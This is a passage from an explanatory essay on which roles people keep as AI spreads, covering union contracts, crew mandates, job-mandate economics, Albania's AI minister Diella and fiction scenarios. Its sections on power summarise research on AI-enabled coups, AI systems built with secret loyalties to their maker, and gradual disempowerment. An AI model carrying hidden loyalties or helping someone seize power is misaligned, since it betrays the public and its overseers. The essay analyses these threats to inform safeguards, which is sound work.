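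Hollywood's writers also won rules about AI after a long strike in 2023. The Writers Guild of America (WGA)'s *Know Your Rights* says that AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as literary material. So under the contract, a studio that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay must pay her as the first writer, not for a rewrite. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that a company must disclose AI material and cannot make a writer use AI, though she may choose to if the company agrees.

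The writers' 2026 contract keeps these rules. According to the WGA's summary, companies must now notify the guild if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The guild can then ask to discuss payment for writers, but the clause doesn't guarantee any. The contract also requires more series to employ two writers besides the showrunner. These rules remove much of what a studio would save by hiring someone to polish an AI draft, but they would matter less if the draft needed no polishing.

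Screen actors could be replaced by a digital replica, which copies a particular actor, or by a "synthetic", an AI-generated performer who looks like a real person but copies nobody identifiable. The best-known synthetic is Tilly Norwood. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had hoped for a "Tilly Tax", which would require producers who used a synthetic to pay into a fund the amount they would have paid an actor. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the tax was unacceptable because studios were not yet using synthetics.

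The studios instead agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract doesn't define. A producer must notify the union and bargain, and must show that a digital replica of an actor would not do as well. If the producer and the union can't agree, the union can seek damages that exceed what an actor would have earned. The union's chief negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which might deter a producer who has already booked a studio.

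The rules on replicas depend mostly on consent. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists new requirements, including consent before a studio uses a replica to dub an actor into another language. But a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), which covers the previous contract. An unknown actor may therefore have little choice, though a star can probably refuse and still get the part.

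| | Dockworkers | Writers | Screen actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ends | September 30, 2030 | May 1, 2030 | June 30, 2030 |
| Forbids | Fully automated terminals; remote cranes for ships | Crediting AI as a writer; making writers use AI | Using replicas to replace strikers where consent is required |
| Permits | Remote yard cranes with agreed staffing | AI drafts, if the company discloses them | Replicas with consent; synthetics that add "significant" value |
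| Pays for | Cargo that dockworkers did not pack | First-writer status for work on an AI draft | At least a day's minimum pay for use of a replica the producer did not create |

Under the rule on synthetics, a replica may count as human performance. An actor could therefore play a role and be paid for it without coming to the set, and might no longer do much acting. Similarly, a professor could remain the instructor of record for a course taught by software.

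All three unions will have to bargain again in 2030, and how much they keep will depend on whether a strike can still hurt their employers. Labor Notes reports that port employers want automation partly to weaken strikes, so the ban on automated terminals protects the dockworkers' bargaining power as well as their jobs. The actors' ban on using replicas during a strike has a similar purpose. But even a strong union can lose jobs gradually. The dockworkers' gangs for container ships lost two posts in 1996 and another in 1998, and the current contract does not restore them.

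### Laws that put a person on board

Union contracts bind only the employers that sign them, so transport unions have also asked for laws. In 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration required trains to carry at least two crew members unless a one-person crew would be at least as safe (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). Unions had pushed for the rule after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, according to Reuters. That train had three people on board, so a minimum of two would not have changed its crew.

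Six railroads and two trade groups sued to overturn the Federal Railroad Administration's two-person crew rule. They objected that the agency had decided in 2019 that the evidence did not support such a rule, and that it had ignored the wages they would save with one-person crews, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. Despite that headline, the court upheld the rule, by two votes to one, in August 2026. It gave the wage savings little weight, partly because the agency might approve exceptions, according to Yale Journal on Regulation. The engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending the Biden-era rule. The National Taxpayers Union maintains in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews already operate safely.

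The exception for equally safe trains makes this a performance-based rule. If software made a train as safe with one crew member as with two, a railroad could ask to run it with one. The rule would then protect far fewer jobs than its supporters hope.

The Teamsters, who represent many US drivers, want a person in trucks and taxis too. In Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025), a delivery van driver argues that no machine can match human judgment on the road. The article also reports that the California Assembly had passed a bill requiring human operators in commercial vehicles. Governor Newsom vetoed earlier bills on driverless trucks in 2023 and 2024. By May 2026, unions had helped stall bills favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls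 in States Nationwide* (2026).

Supporters of mandates for human operators in taxis often say plainly that they want to protect jobs. A proposed ordinance in Boston would require a study of how robotaxis affect drivers' employment, then a human safety operator in each car (Bloomberg Government, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). Its sponsors say it is needed to protect drivers' jobs (Reason, 2025). In New York, State Senator Luis Sepulveda introduced a bill that would keep a driver at the wheel of every taxi. He told Streetsblog that he isn't against the technology but can't support leaving so many people without an income (*Bronx Pols Push to Kill Waymo Before It Can Grow*).

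Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, defends driverless cars with its own safety research, and some doctors call them a public health imperative. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports that Uber wants laws requiring networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, which would stop Waymo from getting too far ahead. A job mandate can therefore protect a company from competition as well as protect drivers' jobs.

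### What it costs to keep a post

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, only Sepulveda's argument about income remains. There are other ways to give people an income, so we have to ask what a job provides that money would not.

Suppose a counselling session costs 60 with a person and 5 with a machine, and clients value both equally. A law requiring a human therapist would make each session cost clients 55 more. The government could instead let them use the machine, collect the 55 they save, and pay it to the therapist. Clients would spend 60 either way. The therapist would get 55 instead of 60, but she would have the hour free.

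The 55 is what the mandate costs clients, but society doesn't lose all of it, because most of it reaches the therapist in either case. The real loss is her time. If she values a free hour at 20, the mandate gives her 5 more in money and takes away an hour worth 20, which leaves her 15 worse off than the cash would. So the mandate is justified only if her work has at least 15 of value beyond its pay. More generally, it does better than cash if

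$$b + e > f - 5$$

where $f$ is the value of her free hour, $b$ is what she gets from the work besides money, and $e$ is what other people get from it, apart from the session itself.

The mandate also prices out some clients, which cash payments would not do if they were funded from general taxes instead of a charge on each session. A client who would pay up to 30 for a session goes without if a human must provide it for 60, but could easily afford the machine at 5.

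Even if the therapist loves her work, so that $b$ is large, she doesn't need a mandate. She could take the cash and offer sessions at the machine's price of 5, and clients who valued both equally would have no reason to refuse. Her income would be 60 again. She would do this whenever $5 + b$ was greater than $f$, which is exactly when her own enjoyment would have justified the mandate. The government has a reason to intervene only if her work benefits others or if she underestimates what it does for her.

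The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs reach the same conclusion with a more general model in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). They find that as income from machines rises and human labour loses value, society should phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. This is the reverse of welfare systems that make the least productive people work for their benefits. Anyone who enjoys the structure or purpose of a job could keep doing it for its own sake. They argue that governments should encourage work if it creates social connections or political stability, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them, but suspect that it would be better in the long run to find other ways to provide these things.

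A wage subsidy interferes less than a mandate because clients can still choose the machine. In his essay for EIG, Ozimek argues for a subsidy, saying that work matters for people's well-being as well as their income, and that redistribution alone might make them want to work less. He acknowledges that a subsidy can only add to demand that already exists. If clients don't care who treats them, the government would have to pay the full 55 to keep the therapist employed. If they would pay 40 more for a person than for a machine, they would pay 45 for her session, and a subsidy of 15 would cover the rest.

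This is an advantage over a mandate, since a smaller subsidy would be enough in jobs where buyers most want a person. So Ozimek's proposal depends on buyers valuing the human touch as much as he expects. If the clients' premium fell from 40 to 10, the subsidy would have to triple to 45. Employers might also keep part of the subsidy by paying lower wages.

Job mandates across a whole economy would slow automation. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, compare deliberately slowing it with taxing capital to pay for a basic income. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction $\theta$ of the remaining human tasks each year:

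$$\dot{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks already automated, and $\dot{\alpha}$ is how fast it rises. If $\theta$ were 2% a year, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks about every 35 years.

Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which holds down their wages. But the economy needs every kind of task, so as machines produce more of everything else, the remaining human tasks become more valuable. If automation is slow enough compared with the growth of capital, this rise in value keeps labour's share of income from disappearing. If automation is faster than a certain speed, the share falls towards zero.

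Slowing automation could therefore protect labour's share, but Bond and Kremens conclude that taxing capital and redistributing the money is the better policy, although both reduce growth. They roughly estimate that the current pace of US automation is below the danger point. This estimate relies on a 2024 forecast of AI's effects over the following ten years, so it could be badly wrong if AI spreads faster than forecast.

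People in the model care only about consumption and free time, so they would miss a job only for its pay, and $b$ and $e$ are zero by assumption. The model gives a good reason not to slow automation merely to support incomes, but it can't show whether work has other value.

### What a payment leaves out

The best evidence that work has value beyond its pay comes from an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) split 745 people into three groups and gave jobs to one group, weekly payments of equal value to another and neither to the third. The jobs improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money did, and 66% of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

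This is strong evidence against the idea that cash can fully substitute for work. But the refugees had few other things to do, whereas a therapist with a good income could join a choir or look after her grandchildren. It is also unclear whether the benefit would last if workers knew that a machine could do the job for a twelfth of the price. People respect a bus driver partly because passengers need her. Someone who sits in a robotaxi because the law requires it might get less respect from others and feel less respect for himself.

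Contact with other people is a stronger reason to support work, because some of its value goes to others. A therapist who leaves her clinic may not consider that her colleagues will miss her at lunch. If enough staff leave, the few who wanted to stay will have no workplace to go to. The company that colleagues give each other is part of $e$, and no individual payment replaces it. A club or volunteer group might replace it, but many people who would never join one still go to work.

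Bargaining power may be the best reason to doubt the comparison with cash, which assumes that the 55 keeps arriving. A dockworker can strike if her employer tries to cut her wages, but someone who lives on a government payment has no work to withhold and must rely on voters and politicians. A mandated job gives a worker bargaining power only if her absence would stop something. A therapist whom a machine could replace the same afternoon has little to bargain with, unless the law also bars the machine from filling in during a strike. Legislators can also repeal a mandate as easily as they can cut a payment.

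### Firms and countries outside the rule

Job mandates work best for services that people have to get locally. If a country requires therapists to be human but a foreign website offers machine sessions for $5, many clients will use the website and the mandate will save few jobs. A requirement for human taxi drivers is easier to sustain because a passenger in Boston can't use a taxi in Phoenix instead.

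The dockworkers' contract needs detailed rules to keep work within the union. If technology lets an employer move dock work elsewhere, the new site must be in the port area and use union labour. A shipping company that sells the trailers used to carry containers must require the buyer to keep union mechanics until September 2030, and the buyer must impose the same condition if it resells the trailers.

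Competition has also forced the union to make concessions. In 2015 it and the employers cut the levies on Caribbean cargo at some southern ports from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents because the charge made it harder for carriers using union labour to compete. The union and employers also acknowledge in their contract that dockworkers could win back container packing only at locally competitive pay and "without any restrictive rules". On the West Coast, where a different union bargains, some terminals already use fully autonomous cranes. If those terminals became much cheaper, importers could send more goods through them and on by rail.

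The railroad rule has a similar weakness. It applies to all the big freight railroads, so none can gain on another by running smaller crews, but they also compete with trucks. If driverless trucks spread while trains still need two people, some freight will move to the roads and the rule will reduce the number of railroad jobs. Film studios that promise to favour human actors also compete for viewers with producers who never signed the contract.

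A wage subsidy avoids some of this, because a subsidised therapist can cost clients no more than the website. But somebody has to pay for the subsidy, and if the owners of machines are taxed to fund it, they may move their capital to a country with lower taxes. Bond and Kremens model a single economy, so capital can't leave in their model. A real country might have to tax something that can't be moved, such as land, or persuade its neighbours to tax capital too.

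## Public office and the keeping of political power

A government that taxes the owners of machines to support everybody else could later stop. Today, stopping would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and perhaps a mutiny, because the government depends on the people it governs. If machines did the work and guarded the state, and the profits of AI firms funded it, a government could ignore its people with much less risk. Some researchers therefore argue that people should keep certain posts because of the power that comes with them, even if AI would do the job well.

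### What states need from their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and neither can run without people. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security service.

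Replacing people with AI would make a government less dependent on its citizens for taxes and work, and without that dependence, elections may not constrain it. Suppose AI firms come to pay most of a country's taxes and machines do most of its policing. Citizens still vote under the same constitution, but a government that ignored the result would lose little revenue and face no disobedient police. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

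Each replacement can look sensible by itself. A tax office that replaces its inspectors may pay refunds in a day instead of two months, and an army that sends drones instead of conscripts loses fewer young people. Governments would also feel pressure to go further, since a country that kept people in these posts might fall behind its rivals. Machines cost less, and they don't take bribes, build a personal following or disobey on grounds of conscience. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of their profits lobbying for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens might enjoy less crime and better services while becoming less and less able to change how they are governed.

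They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this. An AI that does exactly what a finance ministry wants is useful to the ministry even if the ministry no longer needs the public.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a state will stop serving people once it no longer needs them. Retired people do little paid work and fight no wars, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions, partly because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials still carry out what voters decide. No country has run a democracy in which almost nobody's work was needed.

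*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled, states might still need people for decades. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment will be complete soon, but it does not undermine the accounts' claims about what would follow if AI could do almost every job.

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, makes a similar argument about incentives. It compares AI to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have governments that neglect their people, because the governments' income comes from those resources. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on states and companies, which would no longer have an incentive to care about regular people. They don't think this is inevitable, and they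 want to keep people economically relevant and strengthen democratic institutions before the disruption arrives.

Norway gives some support to the second half of that plan. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so their government never stopped needing them. If AI can do almost everything better and more cheaply, the first half of the plan, keeping people economically relevant, may be impossible, and institutions would have to preserve people's political power without it.

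### People who can refuse an order

Soldiers and officials can stop a seizure of power by refusing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle. They point out that even dictators rely on other people to keep them in power. A head of state who replaced those people with AI systems loyal only to him would need no supporters. They also warn that the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the state buys, and that a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup.

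An AI aligned with the state that bought it could not be secretly loyal to its maker. But alignment does not rule out an army loyal to one man, because a system that reliably does what a president intends will also help him stay in office after losing an election if that is what he intends.

People's refusal to obey can stop being an effective check on a government long before machines have replaced them all. Suppose a government needs at least 800 of its 1,000 police officers to crush a peaceful protest, and 300 of them would refuse. Only 700 obey, so the order fails. The government then replaces 400 officers with machines that obey every order. If the same proportion of the remaining 600 refuse, 420 obey. Together with the machines they make 820, which is enough to crush the protest even though the force is still 60% human.

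In general, if a share $r$ of the people would refuse and the government needs a share $t$ of the whole force, the order succeeds once the automated share reaches

$$m = 1 - \frac{1-t}{r}$$

In the example, $m$ is one third. If 40% of officers would refuse, $m$ rises to a half. The formula leaves out how refusals spread. An officer is more likely to lower her shield if the one beside her has done so. The formula also assumes each machine does the work of one officer. If each could do the work of five, the government would need far fewer machines.

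Refusing orders has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army jailed him, and the crackdown went ahead because other commanders obeyed.

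A senior official who refuses an order may warn the public even if someone else carries it out. In October 1973 US President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line fired the prosecutor that same evening, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor. An AI system that carried out the dismissal would have given the public no such warning.

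These examples suggest that the number of people matters more in some roles than in others. One attorney general can alert a country, but stopping an army usually takes hundreds or thousands of soldiers.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Rival governments have agreed that humans should keep at least one decision. After meeting in Lima in November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and does not define control. A loose reading would allow AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, which a president would have a few minutes to approve.

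The case of Stanislav Petrov, which people often cite in defense of human control, is mainly an argument against relying on faulty equipment. Petrov was a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. He judged that a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported that the alarm was false. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, and his judgment was needed only because of that error.

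Today's arrangements for nuclear weapons hardly satisfy the argument from power, because an American president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. The statement by Biden and Xi guards against a launch that no person chose, but not against a bad decision by one person. Guarding against that would require a law that makes a launch depend on the agreement of a second person who is free to refuse.

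### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system named Diella would join his government as a minister. Diella was already an assistant on e-Albania, a website where people obtain official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and that tenders would become completely free of corruption. The government did not say who would oversee the system or what would stop people from manipulating it.

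Rama had a serious argument for appointing a machine. Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030 and must show progress against corruption. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. He added that Albania is "a country of cousins", where it is hard to deal completely fairly. A human procurement minister might have to reject a bid from a brother-in-law she sees every week.

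Diella has no legal powers. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), it described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and found that the decrees did not appoint it to the Council of Ministers. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) explains that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to Diella because it is a program.

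Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also said technology cannot create, expand or transfer a public power, and that the official who holds the power by law always remains responsible for what a system like Diella does. An official who awarded a road contract on Diella's advice would therefore have to answer for the award.

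The majority did not decide whether an AI could be a minister. It held that the decrees concerned one person, Rama, and set no general rule it could review, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government could not justify the title by calling it a matter of image. Diella's appointment remains in force, according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026).

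There is little evidence that Diella has done anything as a minister. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a year after the announcement, it had no ministry and its role in tenders was still unclear. Rama described Diella more modestly at the United Nations that month, calling it an "instrument" that would make public services more accessible, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Anila Bisha, the actress who lent Diella her face and voice, is suing the government for €1 million. She says she agreed to their use for the assistant on e-Albania, not for a member of the cabinet.

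The agency that built Diella is under criminal investigation. 24 Ore's *OCCRP* summarises an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors suspect the agency's leaders of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and they allege that bribes were paid. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and the suspect contracts do not include Diella's development.

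One episode from the case shows how little a program that scored every bid fairly might achieve alone. In August 2025, a group of people with a police siren and a uniform seized Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless his company dropped its complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The program would have had no record of the threat.

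A harsher criticism, published in European Western Balkans (2025), is that Albania has come to resemble a one-party state in which the ruling party has captured nearly every institution. In such a country, an AI that awarded contracts would shift power from corrupt officials to whoever controlled the AI. The prime minister could then favour a company by changing a setting, without persuading a minister who might refuse or talk to a journalist.

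### The case for AI in office

Diella is a poor test of what an aligned system could do, because it is not very capable and not independent of the people it was supposed to oversee. A better system might deserve office more than many current officeholders do. Rich countries spend roughly an eighth of national income on public contracts, so even a small reduction in bribery would save enough money to build many hospitals.

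AI might also represent voters better than legislators do. A member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents and can't ask each of them about every bill. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software agent that would learn her views and vote on laws for her. AI already has some of the necessary skills. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, groups discussed divisive political questions while an AI drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

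Human legislators set a low standard in some respects. In a 2014 study of 1,779 US policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for what the rich and organised interest groups wanted. Critics reply that the rich and the middle class agree on most of those questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Still, an AI delegate would not need donors and could read every bill in full.

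The power to refuse can do harm too. Sheriffs in the American South used it to leave lynchings unpunished. Soldiers stage coups as well as prevent them, as Myanmar's army did in 2021 when it overthrew an elected government. Machines that obeyed only lawful orders would refuse to shoot protesters or occupy the parliament. If the 400 machines in the police example refused along with the 180 officers, only 420 of the 1,000 would obey, compared with 700 in the all-human force.

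Reserving an office for a person may not keep its power with humans. If a minister accepts all of an AI's advice, she holds the title, but the AI or whoever writes its instructions makes the decisions. Voters might be worse off than if the AI held the post openly, because elections would focus on the minister instead of on whoever makes the decisions.

### Who controls the machines

An AI delegate or a law-abiding robot soldier is only as trustworthy as the process for updating its software and deciding which orders are lawful. A businessman who wants to sway a parliament today must bribe its members one by one, and any of them might report him. If one company supplied ten million voters with delegates, a single software update could shift millions of votes on the same day. The voters might not notice, particularly if they also relied on their delegates to tell them what was in each bill.

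Some people conclude that we should worry more about who owns and controls AI than about who holds each post. If citizens owned the machines in equal shares, and a general's weapons obeyed only orders that an independent court had approved, it might not matter much whether the general was human. A human general would not be much of a safeguard if a private company could switch off the army's drones. Davidson and colleagues mostly recommend safeguards on the control of AI. They want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier.

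This view is right about ministers and generals who don't control their own systems. But ownership and votes also depend on enforcement. A citizen's share in the machines is worth something only if a court upholds her claim and someone enforces the ruling. An election removes a president only if his palace guards obey the winner. If those guards are machines that still obey the old president, her share and her vote may both be worthless.

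Technical safeguards could make this less likely, for instance if changing the guards' instructions required separate approval from the parliament and the supreme court. The safety of the state would then depend on the few dozen people able to give that approval. Even if they were carefully chosen, a would-be dictator could threaten them much more easily than he could win over several hundred police officers whose names he didn't know. That is a good argument for keeping large numbers of people in the police and the army, even if that is less efficient, and for dividing control over the machines as well. It is a much weaker argument for keeping people in the tax office, where a single official can rarely stop a president from gaining unlimited power.

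If human soldiers fought less well than machines, a country that kept them might lose a war to one that didn't, and its citizens would then have no say in how they were governed. A country could instead use machines at its borders and only people in forces that operate at home, where a coup would take place. But someone could turn the machines against the country itself, so the government would also need a way to disable them that didn't depend on their commander.

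### Real and nominal office

The British monarchy is an example of a purely nominal human office. No bill becomes law without royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. If the king refused assent against the government's wishes, he would probably lose the power to do so, and perhaps the throne as well.

A real office-holder can refuse, and her refusal changes what happens. To refuse, she needs sources of information other than the system she is supposed to check. A defence minister who learns about a border incident only from the AI that recommends a counterattack has no grounds to disagree. An office-holder also needs enough time, and protection from the person she may have to oppose. A police chief whom the president can dismiss by telephone has less power than one whom only a court can remove, even if their job descriptions are identical.

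Citizens also need some power over the official, because an official who could refuse anything and whom nobody could remove would be another ruler. Elections, courts and fixed terms limit her, but they work only if AI systems obey her successor as soon as she leaves office.

How often a minister agrees with the AI is weak evidence of whether she holds real power. If she approved all 1,000 of its recommendations last year, she might be a figurehead, or the recommendations might all have been good. Airports test security staff by sending fake weapons through the scanners, and a parliament could similarly have an auditor slip a few plainly unlawful proposals into the minister's papers. If she signed them, her office would be nominal. If she rejected them, the auditor would still have to check whether the AI dropped the proposals or sent them to her deputy.

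## How fiction and policy scenarios divide roles between humans and AI

Some writers have imagined whole societies in which people hold the posts while machines do the work. Such a scenario can show how a law, a job market and an election might affect each other, which is hard to do in a survey. But its author chooses every event, so it is an argument by example rather than evidence of what will happen. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

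Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break together with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

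Stories and scenarios are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each: which roles stay human, what keeps them human, who enforces this, and whether the author approves.

### Jobs approving what AI has decided

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), by the blogger L Rudolf L, assumes that researchers learn to control an AI's goals in time. By the end of the 2020s, an office worker in a rich country attends a team meeting, checks on the AI systems, and approves the decisions that a law or contract requires her to approve. This takes a few hours, and she spends the rest of the day chatting or looking at her phone and feels guilty about it.

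Laws reserve some of these jobs for humans. In the story, a populist wing of the US Democratic Party campaigns to require that humans fill many corporate and government roles. Critics object that these people would merely rubber-stamp the AI's decisions and collect a salary. Some supporters agree, and say the jobs are meant to give people an income with little disruption until the country can afford a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everybody. The Republicans call the plan a jobs programme for Democratic voters and win the 2028 election, but the European Union passes a milder version the same year.

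Governments in the story often use AI to check that people are supervising AI. Companies admit in private that their staff don't really supervise the AI. Some firms run entirely by AI move to countries with looser rules.

Employers also have their own reasons to keep people. Some fire many of their staff, then discover that one of them knew something essential, but can't tell which one. Others attract online mobs and angry politicians. Most companies are already more profitable than before, so they keep the staff they have and don't replace anyone who retires. This seems plausible for a company with comfortable profits but less so for one whose competitors have no staff, and in the story the pressure to cut jobs keeps growing.

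The blogger Scott Alexander found the approval jobs the most interesting part. In a comment that Scene Wiki's *L Rudolf L* reproduces, he describes "a sort of vapid jobs program" in which people spend forty hours a week at useless meetings, telling each other what the AIs did. He thinks governments would use safety as a pretext for these jobs, which he compares to the "hereditary fiefdoms" of American dockworkers. He also says he wants to challenge some of the scenario's assumptions, namely that progress is extremely slow and that alignment is solved.

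The comparison is only partly right, because dockworkers can close the ports by striking, while a strike by office workers whose only job was to approve an AI's decisions would stop just the approvals.

### Who keeps the customers

In the scenario, AI is better than any person at sales calls by about 2030, so the people who still deal with customers mostly keep that work because a law protects their jobs, their employer is reluctant to fire them, or they have friends in the right positions.

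Call-centre workers in poorer countries lose their jobs first, because a company can replace a foreign contractor without dismissing anyone at home. India and the Philippines suffer most. In many countries, lawyers keep their jobs because laws keep AI out of their profession. Young people in rich countries find few openings, and those who get office jobs need charm and good manners more than intelligence, which the AI supplies.

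Robots then threaten manual work too. Manufacturers ship about 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, which do roughly the work of 80 million people because they can work longer hours. The US government responds with the PROSPER Act, which bars robot makers from selling household services directly to the public. Only local owners may sell these services, each with a licence for one small territory. L Rudolf L compares this to car dealerships, and many US states do restrict carmakers from selling directly to drivers.

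His example is Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, who takes out a government loan and buys ten plumbing robots. The robots fix the pipes, while an AI plans the work and does the accounts. Smith does very little, but he is officially a small-business owner, and nobody can say he lives on welfare. This arrangement splits the role of plumber, giving the work to the robots and the standing and income to Smith.

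However, his robots are much the same as everyone else's, so open competition would reduce his profit to nothing. Licence holders therefore try to stop local officials from licensing anyone new. The people who began with the most money and connections usually win. Within a few years, a handful of families own most of what still produces an income, and other people try to marry into them.

The scenario also suggests why job mandates might fail politically. In the 2032 election, the Democrats offer more "meaning-creating" posts in government, education and law, along with retraining for manual workers. Many voters don't want to retrain for a ceremonial post in a bureaucracy whose culture they dislike. They would rather own a robot business, although its owner may be no more useful than a bureaucrat.

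Other countries in the story choose differently. By 2036 almost everyone in the European Union lives on some kind of state payment, which they earn by taking part in a system of bureaucracies and cultural rites too complicated for anyone to understand without AI. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks and take in immigrants from rich countries who can't cope with AI. Every role there stays human, but L Rudolf L doesn't describe how well people live, so we can't judge from his scenario whether the ban was worth it.

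He clearly thinks the overall result is bad. By 2040, factories produce over a thousand times as much as in 2025. AI makes nearly every decision that matters, and the people who own the companies see their wealth rise without understanding why. Governments find it hard to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. Because 1% of a thousandfold increase is still ten times the original amount, most people can expect to be comfortable eventually, but they have no say in what happens to the other 99%.

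One reader of L Rudolf L's story asked why people need to understand the world if their AI systems are fully helpful. The question is a good one, since an aligned AI could warn Joe Smith that his government was about to abandon him. L Rudolf L's answer in the story is that each AI serves its owner faithfully, but the owners compete, and competition rewards whatever spreads fastest. His plot gives some reason to doubt this. When the United States and China launch weapons at each other's bases on Mars, their AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system before the weapons arrive. If AI can end a conflict like that, it might also help people agree to keep more power for themselves.

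Leaders' self-image, as well as the law, protects people in the scenario. Replying to another reader, L Rudolf L called self-image the most important restraint. American politicians see themselves as lovers of freedom and China's leaders see themselves as heirs to a civilisation, so neither wants to be the one who lets ordinary people starve. This protects people's lives better than their roles, since a leader can feel generous just by sending everybody a cheque.

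### Visas for software

In L Rudolf L's comic short story *Survival without dignity*, the law keeps almost every paid role human. A man wakes from a coma in 2045 and learns that AI took a huge number of jobs in 2027 and 2028. People whose jobs were threatened formed a political bloc to get AI out of the workplace. By then AI systems had legal personhood and companies were training them in the United Arab Emirates, so the United States could treat them as immigrants.

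Each AI must now apply for an H-1B, a real American visa for skilled workers. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for applicants with a master's degree. Applicants must interview in person, which leads companies to build the first good walking robots. An AI that works as both an engineer and a designer needs two visas, and one that does the work of several employees counts as several. The yearly limit is about one visa for every 2,000 people in today's US workforce.

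AI companions can enter as tourists for 180 days a year if they do no productive work, and people go back to talking to each other for the rest of the year.

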